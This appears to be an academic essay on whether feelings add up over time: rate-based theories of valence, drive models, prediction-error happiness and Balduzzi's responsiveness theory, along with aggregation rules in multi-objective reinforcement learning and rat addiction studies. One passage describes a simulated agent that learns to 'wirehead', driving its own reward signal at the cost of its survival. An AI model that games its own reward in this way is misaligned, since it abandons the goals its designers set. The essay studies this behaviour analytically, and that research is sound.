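Keramati and Gutkin use a hill walk to explain their drive model. Someone walks for an hour between two fixed points, and her height stands for how far her body is from its ideal state. If she records her height every minute and adds up the figures, the total depends on her route, because an hour spent mostly in the valley gives a lower total than an hour on the ridge. If she instead adds up her descents and subtracts her climbs, the total is the starting height minus the finishing height, whatever route she takes. Only this second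 total depends solely on the end points, although Keramati and Gutkin write that the summed height does. Adding up valence therefore tells us how much good or bad feeling there was if valence is like height, but only how the end compares with the beginning if it is like descent.

### Theories that make valence a rate

The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed in 1990 that feelings reflect how fast a person is moving towards or away from their goals. On this view, a student who is writing an essay quickly could feel good even with most of it unwritten, while one who is stuck on the last page could feel bad.

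Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence as the rate at which free energy falls. Free energy, which organisms also minimise in Solms and Friston's account, is an upper limit on how surprising an agent's sensations are, given what it expects. In Joffily and Coricelli's account, an agent is hopeful when free energy is falling faster and faster, and happy when the fall is slowing down. It is fearful when free energy is rising faster and faster, and unhappy when the rise is slowing down. They think valence is useful because it regulates learning. Negative valence suggests that the world has changed, so the agent should give more weight to recent experience.

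These valences add up to the free energy at the start minus the free energy at the end. But Joffily and Coricelli say an organism's fitness depends on surprise averaged over all the states it visits, which is an average of levels. An animal that was badly surprised all its life and recovered on its last day could have a high total valence and very low fitness.

*Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* (Pattisapu, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) defines valence as how good an outcome is minus how good the agent expected it to be. Its simulated agents searched a set of locations for a missing object. One agent correctly remembered where the object was and stayed calm throughout. Another, sure of the wrong location, became "angry" when the object wasn't there and had strongly positive valence when it found the object elsewhere. Pattisapu and colleagues report that all their agents ended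 near neutral whether or not they found the object. This fits poorly with their description of one agent that was certain an absent object was in one of the locations and swung between anger and depression.

Keramati and Gutkin define reward as the fall in drive, which is also a rate of change, and Yoshida and colleagues kept this definition in 2025. Applying it to feelings requires assuming that valence follows the same rule.

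### Adding up falls in drive

Let D(t) be the drive at time t. If valence is the fall in drive, its sum from time 0 to time T is

[D(0) − D(1)] + [D(1) − D(2)] + … + [D(T−1) − D(T)] = D(0) − D(T)

Every drive between the first and the last appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. As with the walker who added up her descents, the total depends only on the start and the end, not on the path between them.

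Suppose two people start with a drive of 10 and end at 0. One eats within the hour. The other gets much hungrier first.

| | Drive at hours 0, 1, 2, 3 | Sum of falls | Sum of falls, each hour counting half as much as the last | Sum of drives after the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short misery | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Long misery | 10, 20, 20, 0 | 10 | −5 | 40 |

The plain sum of falls is 10 for both. It would still be 10 if the second person had stayed at 20 for thirty years before eating. This is a serious problem for combining a rate theory with Edgeworth's area or with a lifetime integral of pleasure minus pain. If pleasure is a fall in drive, that integral depends only on a person's drive at birth and at death.

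Discounting changes this. Let g be a discount factor below 1, so that each step counts g times as much as the one before. If the agent looks ahead forever, the total is

Σₜ gᵗ [D(t) − D(t+1)] = D(0) − (1 − g) Σₜ gᵗ D(t+1)

where both sums start at t = 0. The drive D(1) now enters with a weight of −1 from the first step and +g from the second, leaving −(1 − g). D(2) enters with −g and +g², leaving −g(1 − g), and so on. In the long misery, g is 0.5 and the total is 10 − 0.5 × (20 + 10) = −5. D(0) is already fixed when the agent chooses, which is why maximising discounted reward also minimises the discounted sum of later drives, as Keramati and Gutkin proved for paths that end at the set point. With an infinite horizon, the result holds for any path on which the drive stays within some limit.

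They conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable. An agent that doesn't discount could let its condition become dangerous, because it can always make up for the loss later.

This is a good answer for an agent choosing what to do next, but a poor one for measuring how well someone's life goes. How much a miserable hour counts depends on the agent's patience. Suppose a fall in drive from 10 to 0 comes ten hours later than it could have. If g is 0.99, the total drops from 10 to about 9. If g is 0.5, it drops to about 0.01. The hunger is the same in both cases, but it barely lowers the patient agent's total. The discounted total is also the same for permanent misery and permanent ease. An agent whose drive is always 10 gets 10 − 10 = 0, and an agent whose drive is always 0 also gets 0. Differences in the total reflect differences in drive levels only when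 the options share a starting point.

Keramati and Gutkin suggest an experiment in which an animal chooses whether to eat a meal before or after a fixed amount of exertion. Its body ends in the same state either way, and they predict that it will eat first. Suppose its drive goes 4, 0, 4 if it eats first and 4, 16, 4 if it eats second. With the discount factor g at 0.5, the discounted falls in drive total 2 for eating first and −6 for eating second, so the model predicts eating first. But an animal that added up its later drive levels and chose the lower total would also eat first, since the totals are 4 and 20. The experiment could count against an undiscounted sum of rates, which is zero in either order, but it could not show whether the animal was adding rates or levels.

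A rate theorist can recover levels by summing valence twice. The first sum is the running total of valence at time t, D(0) − D(t), which is how much better off the agent is than when it started. After each hour, the running totals are 10, 10 and 10 in the short misery and −10, −10 and 10 in the long misery. Adding these gives 30 and −10, which ranks the two correctly. But on the rate theory these running totals are states of the body, not feelings, and the theorist could have added up those states in the first place.

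### Happiness as a prediction error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose that an agent's happiness at each step is

happiness = r + γ · V(after) − V(before)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, V is its estimate of future rewards, and γ is its discount factor. The agent is happy when events turn out better than it expected. In Daswani and Leike's example, Mary gets a free drink on a plane and then hears that the engines have failed. The drink is a small reward, but her estimate of future rewards falls so far that she is unhappy overall. They set aside whether an agent consciously feels any of this.

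One of their reasons for not equating happiness with reward is a version of the missing-zero problem. If a programmer adds 5 to every reward, the agent's task stays the same, but its total reward grows by an extra 5 at every step. Once the agent has learned to expect the extra 5, its prediction errors are the same as before. Prediction errors therefore have a natural zero, "as good as expected", but no natural unit. Multiplying every reward by 3 eventually multiplies the calculated happiness by 3, so we still can't use the numbers to tell which of two agents is happier.

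The same cancellation happens here. Suppose a guest expects 10 units of pleasure from a three-hour party and revises that estimate as the party goes on. For simplicity, γ is 1.

| Hour | Pleasure | Expected from the rest of the party | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | falls from 10 to 4 | 3 + 4 − 10 = −3 |
| 2 | 4 | rises from 4 to 6 | 4 + 6 − 4 = 6 |
| 3 | 5 | falls from 6 to 0 | 5 + 0 − 6 = −1 |

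Her happiness totals 2, which is the 12 units of pleasure minus the 10 she expected at the start. What she thought during the party makes no difference. With discounting and an infinite horizon, the result is

discounted sum of happiness = discounted sum of rewards − V(start)

as long as her estimates stay within some limit and she doesn't revise them between one step and the next, when no happiness would register the change. A guest who had expected only 2 units would have totalled 10 from the same party.

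Low expectations raise total happiness only if they leave the agent's choices unchanged. Daswani and Leike describe an agent that can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or accept a reward of −1 to reach a place that gives 2 at every later step. A slightly pessimistic agent never moves, so its happiness is always 0. A slightly optimistic one moves, and is unhappy for one step and then happy for many. With γ at 0.5, its discounted rewards add up to −1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1, so its happiness totals just under 1. An agent that always expected less than the worst possible outcome would be happy at every step, but Daswani and Leike point out that it would not do anything sensible.

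They also prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero at every step. It can still be lucky or unlucky, but the luck averages out. They use this to explain why people tend to return to their usual level of happiness after winning a lottery or having an accident. They admit that this does not explain why some people are usually happier than others.

The same proof shows that total happiness is a poor guide to action. If V(start) is an accurate estimate for whichever plan the agent follows, every plan has an expected total of zero, so a life of torture ranks the same as a life of ease. If V(start) is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the plan, total happiness ranks plans the same way as adding up their rewards would.

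Daswani and Leike tested their definition on 17,658 players of Rutledge's smartphone game. Its predictions correlated with reported happiness at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.60 for Rutledge's equation and 0.59 for a discounted sum of recent rewards. They call the result inconclusive. In this game, the expected reward was close to zero, so receiving a reward and receiving more than expected were nearly the same.

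### Feeling as movement away from death

*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, 2026) gives the most detailed theory of valence as a rate of change. Balduzzi proposes that an animal feels good when its internal signals indicate that it is moving away from death, and bad when they indicate that it is moving closer. The feeling is stronger when the movement is faster.

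Balduzzi measures an animal's distance from death by its responsiveness. An animal's actions, which for him include the firing of single neurons, depend on many adjustable settings inside it. Its Jacobian is a table of how much a slight change in each setting would change each action. The Jacobian's scale is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. When the scale is zero, none of the animal's actions respond to anything, which is roughly what it is to be dead. Balduzzi thinks this gives valence a reference point from physics, whereas in a drive model the modeller has to choose the set points.

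Let λ be the logarithm of the scale, and let u₁, u₂ and so on be the animal's internal inputs, such as activity in its pain receptors, hormones that signal its energy reserves, and forecasts built on these signals. Valence is

v = Σₖ (∂λ/∂uₖ) · (duₖ/dt)

The calculation multiplies how strongly λ depends on each signal by how fast that signal is changing, then adds the results. Changes in λ are felt only if they pass through a signal. Balduzzi needs this condition because a general anaesthetic reduces responsiveness faster than almost anything else, yet doesn't feel terrible. A stroke can also destroy a large area of the brain painlessly, because brain tissue has no pain receptors.

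The logarithm makes a change matter more the closer the animal is to zero. If the scale is 10, gaining 5 raises λ by 0.41 and losing 5 lowers it by 0.69. Balduzzi uses this to explain negativity bias, the tendency for bad events to affect people more than equally large good ones. Other curves that flatten out, such as a square root, would also make losses count for more, but he chose the logarithm because its rate of change doesn't depend on the unit of measurement. Losing 5 and then regaining it still totals −0.69 + 0.69 = 0, because the recovery starts from a lower level. Negativity bias therefore doesn't change the sum once the animal has recovered.

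The logarithm also explains why food is better when one is hungry. Balduzzi's model of a body multiplies all activity by E/(E + E₀), where E is the body's energy reserves and E₀ is a constant. If E₀ is 1, a meal that raises the reserves from 1 to 2 raises λ by 0.29, and one that raises them from 9 to 10 raises it by 0.01. If only this energy loop is running, the valences telescope as drive did, so a month of hunger and a missed lunch have the same total if the reserves begin and end at the same levels. In a fuller model, some of the change in λ is unfelt, so the felt total may differ from the overall change.

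### An exact sum over parts

Balduzzi's valence is the exact sum of contributions from different parts of the body. Each part's share is the square of its responsiveness divided by the sum of the squares. If two parts have a responsiveness of 3 and 1, their shares are 0.9 and 0.1. If internal signals are lowering the first part's responsiveness by 10% a minute and raising the second's by 20% a minute, valence is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.2 = −0.07 per minute. Balduzzi treats mixed feelings as terms of opposite sign, like these. Pain has a location because it affects the injured part most, whereas hunger has none because it lowers activity everywhere in the same proportion.

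Valence also splits exactly into two parts by cause, one grounded and one ungrounded. The grounded part comes from changes in what keeps the animal alive, such as its energy or tissue. The ungrounded part comes from anything else that changes the signals, such as a false alarm. Phantom limb pain can be ungrounded, and so is the relief from a drug that reduces pain without repairing the damage.

The chain rule of calculus splits the rate of change of any smooth function into an exact sum like this one. The sum has one term for hunger and others for pain, so it resembles the inter-domain sum that earlier experiments failed to establish, but it is not evidence that feelings add up. The weights also change with the state of the body, and when needs interact, even the division between them is partly arbitrary. In one simulation, Balduzzi let hunger reduce the effect of pain signals on activity.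 This produced a term that multiplied hunger and pain together, and he acknowledges that assigning part of it to each is a convention. The hungrier the simulated body was, the less an injury hurt through its pain receptors, but the total hurt barely changed because more of it came through deeper hunger.

Some of Balduzzi's simulations only confirm what his definitions imply. When he blocked the signal from the energy reserves, for instance, the reserves ran down and valence stayed at zero. The simulations in which the body learns are more informative. He let it learn how far pain signals should raise or lower activity in the injured part and everywhere else. When he trained it to preserve its energy and tissue, it learned to guard the injury and rest, and injuries that took more resources to repair came to hurt more.

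Balduzzi then trained the body to maximise λ itself, including any boost from its pain signals. It learned to become more active everywhere when injured. The injury felt good at first, but the energy reserves soon collapsed, the tissue was lost and the running total of valence fell far below the total for the body that had learned to rest. He calls this body a wirehead, an agent that drives its own reward signal instead of getting what the signal is supposed to track. This training targeted a level, responsiveness at each moment, rather than a sum of valence. Summing valence over the whole injury would have ranked the wirehead below the resting body, but stopping the sum before the collapse would have ranked it first.

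On this theory, language models have no valence, because nothing they do maintains their power supply and they have no internal signals that depend on it. A robot that recharges itself would not qualify either if it ran at full strength until its battery cut out. If it had learned to recharge, and its responsiveness fell smoothly with a signal of its charge, it would meet the condition of sustaining itself. Balduzzi would still require it to be a single subject of experience.

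### Steady pain and lasting contentment

Rate theories have obvious difficulty explaining pain that stays the same. Joffily and Coricelli class constant free energy as neutral even when surprise is high, and Balduzzi assigns a valence of about zero to a body whose condition is steady, however close it is to death. Yet many people's backs still hurt even though the pain is no worse than it was last year.

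Balduzzi replies that steady pain is less steady than it seems, because weak pain tends to fade and stronger pain tends to intensify as the nervous system becomes more sensitive to it. He accepts that if pain persisted while its signals stayed constant, this would count against his theory. The cold-water experiment does not settle whether this happens, because although the students were still in pain after a minute, their hands were presumably still getting colder.

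His reply works better for pains that last minutes than for pains that last years. Suppose a pain lowers λ at a rate equivalent to losing 1% of responsiveness a minute. After one day, responsiveness would have fallen by a factor of about two million. Balduzzi allows unfelt changes to offset the felt ones, so the person need not become unresponsive. But the unfelt changes would then have to raise responsiveness nearly two millionfold every day for as long as the back ached. Fluctuations in the pain signals would not solve this, because each improvement would feel as good as the preceding worsening felt bad.

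A rate theorist could instead measure progress against an expected rate. If someone expects to recover by 2 units a week and does not recover at all, valence is −2 a week even though nothing changes. The total over T weeks is then the actual improvement minus 2T, so a long period of misery has a worse total than a short one. This is a better reply, but it makes the badness of pain depend on expecting to recover. It implies that pain should not feel bad to a patient who has had it unchanged for twenty years and expects no change.

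Daswani and Leike do not face this problem, because they identify pleasure with reward and only happiness with prediction error. The patient's pain can be a large negative reward every day while her happiness returns to zero. But then how the pain feels is a level rather than a rate of change, and hedonic valence corresponds more to the pain than to the happiness.

Lasting contentment raises the same difficulty on the positive side. Someone can sit comfortably in a garden all afternoon without anything getting better. *How mood tunes prediction* (2020) suggests that mood reflects how people expect free energy to change. A person could therefore be in a good mood for as long as she expected improvement. This may describe a hopeful mood, but it does not fit someone who is content because she expects tomorrow to be like today.

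Rates still explain some things that levels do not. Balduzzi points out that the end of a pain feels like relief while the body is still worse off than before the pain began. Valence may have a component of each kind. Suppose each hour's valence is the fall in drive minus a tenth of the drive during that hour. Someone whose drive is at 4 when we begin counting loses 0.4 for every hour she waits for supper, and gains 4 when supper takes the drive to zero, however long she has waited. Her total is positive if she waits less than ten hours, zero at exactly ten and −36 at a hundred.

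## How a weighted sum can choose self-destruction, and what prevents it

A total lets gains in one place make up for losses in another, whether it adds up levels of feeling or changes in feeling. This does little harm when the loss is minor, such as a late supper, but a theorist who uses fixed weights may also have to accept that a large enough pleasure would make up for death.

### When a gain outweighs death

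Suppose an agent can improve one domain by g, but only by letting its water fall to the viability limit, the level at which it dies. The fall lowers its score for water by L. If u and w are the fixed weights on the two domains, the weighted sum ranks the fatal option higher whenever

u · g > w · L

If L is finite and g has no upper limit, some gain will be large enough, because any gain above w · L / u is enough. Doubling the weight on water doubles the gain required, but a gain that large is still possible.

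An agent might have a score from 0 to 10 for each of company, food and water. The scores describe its condition, so a 0 in any domain is fatal rather than neutral. Option A gives it (10, 10, 0.1), which means plenty of company and food but almost no water. Option B gives it (5, 5, 5). With equal weights, A totals 20.1 and B totals 15, so the agent picks A, which leaves it nearly dead of thirst.

A designer could put more weight on water. With a weight of w, A scores 20 + 0.1w and B scores 10 + 5w, so the agent chooses B when w exceeds 10/4.9, or about 2.04. But if the score for company has no upper limit, an unusually good party could raise it to 30. A would then score 40 + 0.1w, and the agent would choose B only if w exceeded 30/4.9, or about 6.12. If the designer had set w to 3 after studying ordinary evenings, the agent would risk its life for the party.

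An additive hedonist can answer that death also deprives the agent of every later feeling. The soldier with the grenade stood to lose 292,000 units, which no realistic pleasure lasting two seconds could match. This is a good answer if pleasure has a ceiling and the agent has a long and pleasant life ahead. But an agent that expected only 8 more units from the rest of its life would give them up for one hour of pleasure at intensity 10. And if pleasure has no ceiling, an intense enough pleasure could outweigh any loss L, including 292,000 units.

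Treating death as a finite loss has the advantage of keeping small risks in proportion. If death is a loss of 292,000 units, a one-in-a-million chance of it is an expected loss of 0.292 units, so an agent can reasonably run that risk for an errand worth 1 unit. Some ways of preventing self-destruction lose this advantage.

### Five repairs

A third option, C = (9, 9, 4), helps distinguish the possible repairs. The plain sum ranks C first, so the agent is in danger only when C is unavailable or A's gains are even larger.

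| Rule | A = (10, 10, 0.1) | B = (5, 5, 5) | C = (9, 9, 4) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 20.1 | 15 | 22 | C, A, B |
| Sum with a ceiling of 6 in each domain | 12.1 | 15 | 16 | C, B, A |
| Sum of logarithms | 2.3 | 4.8 | 5.8 | C, B, A |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 5 | 4 | B, C, A |
| Exclude any score below 2, then add | excluded | 15 | 22 | C, B |
| Water first, the rest only to break ties | 0.1 | 5 | 4 | B, C, A |

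With a ceiling of 6, no party can make A beat B, because anything above 6 counts as 6. The ceiling has to be low enough for the number of domains. At a ceiling of 8, A would total 16.1 and beat B again, and even at 6, nine domains at the ceiling and one at 0.1 total 54.1, which is more than ten domains at 5. To be safe, the loss at the viability limit must be larger than everything the other domains could contribute together. The ceiling also makes the agent ignore real improvements above it, so (6, 6, 4) and (9, 9, 4) now have the same score.

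Taking logarithms before adding makes each extra unit worth less than the one before, and makes a loss count for more when the score is near zero. Adding the logarithms ranks options in the same order as multiplying their scores, which is how Lewis and Cañamero measured their robot's comfort. The products are 10 for A, 125 for B and 324 for C. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so nothing can make up for death. However, a score above 125 for company would still make up for nearly dying.

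Scoring death as minus infinity also causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. An option with a one-in-a-billion chance of death has an expected score of minus infinity, and so does an option with a 90% chance. Since almost everything an agent does carries some risk of death, the rule gives crossing a quiet road the same score as crossing a minefield.

Ranking options by their lowest score also keeps the agent from choosing A, however good the party. But it places B above C, although C is four units better in two domains and only one unit worse in the third. Summing logarithms places C above B, and which ranking is right depends on how dangerous a score of 4 is. Using the minimum clearly fails when the agent can't improve its lowest score. If an illness holds one domain at 1, then (10, 10, 1) and (1, 1, 1) count as equally good, so the agent has no reason to eat.

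A hard constraint excludes options that cross a line, and the agent chooses among the rest by adding up their values. With the line at 2, it excludes A and selects C. A line at 4.5 would also exclude C. Wherever the line is, the rule treats options on either side of it very differently. For example, a line at 2 permits (2, 2, 2) and forbids (10, 10, 1.9). If every option crosses the line, as may happen to someone already lost in a desert, the rule can't guide the choice.

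Hard constraints also need a rule about risk, because no option keeps an agent above the line with certainty. A designer might allow any act with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. An agent that ran that risk once a day for fifty years would have about an 84% chance of dying.

Lexical priority, which some philosophers give to higher pleasures, would here put water ahead of everything else. This rule selects B, but it would also select (1, 1, 5.01) over B for an extra hundredth of a unit of water. If safety had the same priority, the agent would refuse to cross a road to buy bread because of the tiny risk. A threshold makes the rule more sensible. Water could come first only until it reaches 4, after which the agent adds up the other scores. B and C both reach 4, so C would win on the sum of its other scores.

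### Soft maximin

A rule that picks the option with the best worst score is known as maximin. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, looked for a softer version, in which the worst score has the most influence but the others still count. They wanted AI systems to balance several human values without sacrificing any of them. Their method passes each score through a curve and then adds the results. The curve that worked best, which they named SFELLA, treats gains and losses differently:

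f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) if x is 0 or below

On this scale, 0 is neutral, so if 5 is the neutral point in the earlier example, A becomes (5, 5, −4.9), B becomes (0, 0, 0) and C becomes (4, 4, −1). A then scores about −130, B scores 0 and C scores about 1.5. For A to score as high as B, the gain in company would have to be about 10⁵⁷. The formal problem remains because gains still have no ceiling and the loss is still finite, but no agent is likely to encounter a gain that large.

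The protection depends heavily on the unit. If we divide all the scores by ten, A becomes (0.5, 0.5, −0.49) and its total is about 0.18, which beats B. The curve is nearly straight for such small numbers, so adding the transformed scores works much like a plain sum. Smith and colleagues allow for a scaling factor on each objective, which could correct this, but they left every factor at 1 in their experiments.

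They also tried curves with different weaknesses. One used 1 − e^(−x) for gains as well as losses, so no domain could contribute more than 1. This ceiling adds safety but makes the agent almost indifferent to large gains. Another kept performance gains linear and squared any violation of a safety objective. A violation of 4.9 then subtracts about 24 from the total, so a performance gain of 25 outweighs it.

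Smith and colleagues tested the curves in small simulated worlds, where an agent earned one reward for finishing a task and another for avoiding damage. In one world, the agent could reach its goal in six moves by leaving doors open, in eight by closing them behind it, or in ten by going around. It lost 10 points in the final evaluation for an open door, so the best route took eight moves. In another world, the agent had to deliver two bottles. If it carried both at once, it might drop one, and it lost 50 points for each bottle left behind.

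The rival agent used lexical priority with a threshold, putting damage avoidance first until it reached an acceptable level. SFELLA learned faster. The rival sometimes stalled when holding two bottles, because it rated any move that would finish the task as too risky and could not put a bottle down. The two agents ended up performing equally well in three of the four worlds, but SFELLA did badly in the fourth, where the agent had to push a box without trapping it against a wall. When the team made the damage signal much weaker or stronger, SFELLA beat its rival in five of sixteen cases and lost in two.

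The team later had agents balance food and drink, then added gold, which did not run down. When a visit to the gold yielded sixteen times as much as one to the food, the SFELLA agent spent about 258 of its last 5,000 steps collecting gold, while an agent whose curve levelled off spent 40. SFELLA gave up a little food and drink for a lot of gold, as its designers intended. But nothing in these worlds could kill the agents, so the experiments do not test whether SFELLA's curve would keep an agent alive.

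### Applying the rule to each moment or to the total

A nonlinear rule can give different answers depending on whether we apply it before or after adding over time. Suppose one agent alternates between (10, 0) and (0, 10] from day to day, while another has a steady (5, 5). After two days, both have totals of (10, 10), so any rule applied only to the totals gives them equal scores. If we take the minimum each day, the steady agent scores 5 and the alternating one scores 0. The order doesn't matter for a plain sum, which gives both agents 20 either way.

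The right order depends on what the numbers represent. If 0 is a fatal level of water, the alternating agent dies on the first day and its average is irrelevant. If the numbers are hours of music and hours of company, a day of one followed by a day of the other may be at least as good as a bit of both every day. Smith and colleagues applied their curves to the agent's estimates of long-run reward, though they say the curves could also apply to each step's reward. A curve applied to the estimates might not reflect a brief fatal shortage if plenty of water were due later.

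*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) applies the minimum to expected long-run totals. In one of its examples, an agent can take (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1) at every step. Ten steps of (1, 1) total (10, 10), while five steps of (3, 0) and five of (0, 3) total (15, 15), so the minimum over totals favours mixing the extremes. Taking the minimum at each step would favour (1, 1).

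In the same example, an agent that maximises a weighted sum may leave one objective at zero forever. With equal weights, ten steps of (3, 0), ten steps of (0, 3) and an even mixture all total 30, so the agent has no reason to prefer the mixture. Unequal weights are worse, because one extreme then scores higher than the mixture. Park and colleagues solve this by giving the agent a small bonus for unpredictable choices, which leads it to mix the two kinds of step.

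But an agent's expected totals can differ from its totals in any single life. An agent could toss a coin once and then take (3, 0) for life if it came up heads and (0, 3) if it came up tails. Its expected totals would be (15, 15), but in every life it could lead, one of the two totals would be zero.

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) compares applying a curve to each step, to the total of each episode, and to the average over many episodes. In its simulation, a company assigns three workers to three toxic tasks every day for a month. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker absorbs about 17.5 units a day, the next about 28 and the least skilled about 56. Harm rises most steeply at around 25 units a day or 400 a month.

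When the curve was applied to each day's dose, the system kept the workers on the tasks that suited their skills. Everyone averaged less than 25 a day, but thirty days at 17.5 add up to 525, well over the monthly level. When the curve was applied to each month's total, the system rotated the workers so that all three ended near 400, though some days were too toxic. When it was applied to the long-run average, the system protected the two more skilled workers at the third's expense.

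Mertens and colleagues then multiplied the scores for the three timescales, so that a plan had to do reasonably well on all of them. But the system gave the most toxic task to the least skilled worker even more often. Within each timescale, the researchers had added up the workers' scores, so two safe workers could make up for one who was badly poisoned. Their curve also flattens at high doses, so further exposure hardly counts once a worker is far over the limit. They conclude that the company needs more staff or better protection. The result also shows that checking every timescale is not enough if the rule still lets one person's safety offset another's harm.

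Applying a curve to totals also makes learning harder, because the agent needs the curve's slope at its true total but can only estimate that total. The slope of a natural logarithm at x is 1/x. If the true total is 2 and the agent estimates 1 half the time and 3 the other half, the slope it calculates averages (1 + 1/3)/2, or about 0.67, instead of the correct 0.5. The agent therefore treats the need as more urgent than it is.

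Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026) show in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that, because of this bias, earlier methods of the same type need about sixteen times as much experience to halve their error, while their own method needs about four times as much. For a widely used family of fairness curves, this guarantee requires every total to stay above some positive number, so it doesn't cover an agent that might run out of water while it learns.

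### Rats that pressed a lever instead of eating

Choices like A sometimes occur in real animals. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) let hungry rats press one lever for food and another for electrical brain stimulation during a short daily session. Some of the rats spent so much of the session on stimulation that they ate too little to survive.

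Growing hunger might not bring such a rat back to the food. In *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962), every rat that ate when experimenters stimulated its lateral hypothalamus also pressed at a high rate to stimulate itself there, and going without food often made rats press much more. Hunger made the stimulation more attractive, but the stimulation did not feed the rat. In such a case, putting more weight on hunger could make things worse.

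Rats that can inject themselves with cocaine regulate their intake, even though cocaine seems like another reward without a ceiling. They begin with a burst of injections and then settle into a steady rhythm. If each injection is larger, they take fewer, so their total intake changes little. Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017), in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, explain this with the drive model. In their theory, cocaine raises an internal variable, probably related to dopamine activity, towards a set point. Each dose also slightly raises the set point, which drifts back down slowly.

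This explains why the length of daily access matters. Rats with one hour a day kept their intake low and stable, while rats with six hours a day gradually came to take 200% more. In the model, the set point can recover in 23 hours without cocaine but not in 18. Simulated rats with three hours a day were borderline.

The rising set point could also explain why punishment stops deterring an animal. Suppose the drive is the square of the gap between the variable and its set point, and a dose raises the variable from 0 to 4. With the set point at 4, the dose reduces drive from 16 to 0, a reward of 16. With the set point at 8, it reduces drive from 64 to 16, a reward of 48. A shock that subtracts 20 from the reward would deter the animal when the set point is 4 but not when it is 8.

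In the actual experiment, shocks quickly suppressed cocaine-taking in both groups of rats. Once the shocks stopped, the rats accustomed to six hours of cocaine access a day returned to their old rate within a 45-minute session, but those accustomed to one hour were still taking less after three sessions. Keramati and colleagues suggest that rats with a higher set point needed cocaine enough to try the lever again and discover that it was safe.

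They also tested a new prediction on 21 rats by cutting the dose to an eighth without warning halfway through a session. If rats keep the drug level fluctuating around a set point, the weaker dose should leave the level too low, and they should press rapidly to raise it. If they take a dose whenever the level drops to a fixed trigger, as earlier models assumed, they should simply switch to a faster steady rate. The rats pressed faster at first, which supports the set-point explanation.

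The theory does not directly explain why a rat would neglect food, because the model includes no other bodily needs. It also implies that cocaine is worthless to an animal that starts with no deficit. Keramati and colleagues accept this, and suggest that most laboratory rats learn to take cocaine because life in a bare cage deprives them of company and stimulation.

### When something else was on offer

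The evidence for this suggestion includes the Rat Park experiments from around 1980, in which rats that lived together in a large, varied enclosure drank much less morphine than rats that lived alone in ordinary cages. Later experiments found similar effects with company, novel objects and other activities. These results show that experiments with one lever in a bare cage can exaggerate how strongly rats prefer a drug to everything else. They don't establish that company and morphine meet the same need, because a rat with more to do also has less time to drink.

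Rats may not rank cocaine very highly. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* reports that almost all rats preferred water sweetened with saccharin to an injection of cocaine. Neither higher doses of cocaine nor a history of escalating cocaine use reversed this preference. Some rats that had strongly preferred cocaine at first switched to saccharin.

Saccharin contains no calories, so these rats were not choosing survival. They also preferred equally sweet sugar, which does feed them, but the saccharin result suggests that taste was enough. An agent that gives up a harmful pleasure for a harmless one may simply be choosing the option with the higher sum, much as an agent that adds picks C over A when C is available.

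*Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* describes a way to measure the size of the preference. Eleven rats could earn cocaine by pressing a lever twice, and the experimenters gradually raised the number of presses required for sweet water to as many as sixteen times the number for cocaine. The ratio of presses at which a rat chose both equally often gives an exchange rate between the two. As with the monkeys that gave up liquid for sugar and fat, the rate may change with the animal's state.

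### Three explanations of self-destructive choice

An agent might ruin itself for a reward for at least three reasons. It may be following an accurate sum of its pleasures, in which case the problem is the summing itself. It may be summing with faulty estimates, weights or discounting. Or it may want the reward far out of proportion to the pleasure it brings, in which case the sum of its pleasures does not drive its choice.

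Some drug use can plausibly be explained by an accurate sum of pleasure and pain. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that many people take drugs for pleasure, to relieve distress or to fit in, and that they may stop when they choose to. Only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many who abuse drugs in their twenties stop without help by their thirties or forties, perhaps because their sums could change as their lives did. An accurate sum is a less plausible explanation when someone sincerely wants to quit and can't. Under the lifetime-integral theory of wanting, that person's choices would be mistakes.

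Faulty estimates can arise from the way brains learn. In many models, an animal updates its estimate of a reward by a fraction of the prediction error, which is the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it expected. If a meal is worth 10 and the animal corrects half the error each time, its estimate goes from 0 to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on towards 10. *Addiction as a computational process gone awry* (2004) proposes that a drug causes a surge of dopamine that adds to the error and that learning can't cancel. Suppose this keeps the error from ever falling below 2. After 8.75, the estimate then rises to 9.75, 10.75, 11.75 and so on. A drug therefore need not be especially pleasant for its estimated value to grow without limit, which is what makes a weighted sum dangerous.

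*A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) extends this model by assuming that long drug use raises the level a reward has to exceed. The higher level can make an animal more impulsive about ordinary rewards. Suppose a reward's value is its size minus the level times the hours of waiting. With the level at 1, a reward of 10 in four hours is worth 6 and a reward of 6 in one hour is worth 5, so the animal waits for the larger reward. With the level at 2, the same rewards are worth 2 and 4, so it takes the smaller one.

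Steep discounting can have a similar effect and can even make death score higher than survival. Suppose an injured animal will feel −4 a day for a week and then +1 a day for a very long time. If each day counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, its future totals about +66, which is higher than the 0 it would get if it died. If each day counts only 0.8 times as much, the same feelings total about −15, so death scores higher.

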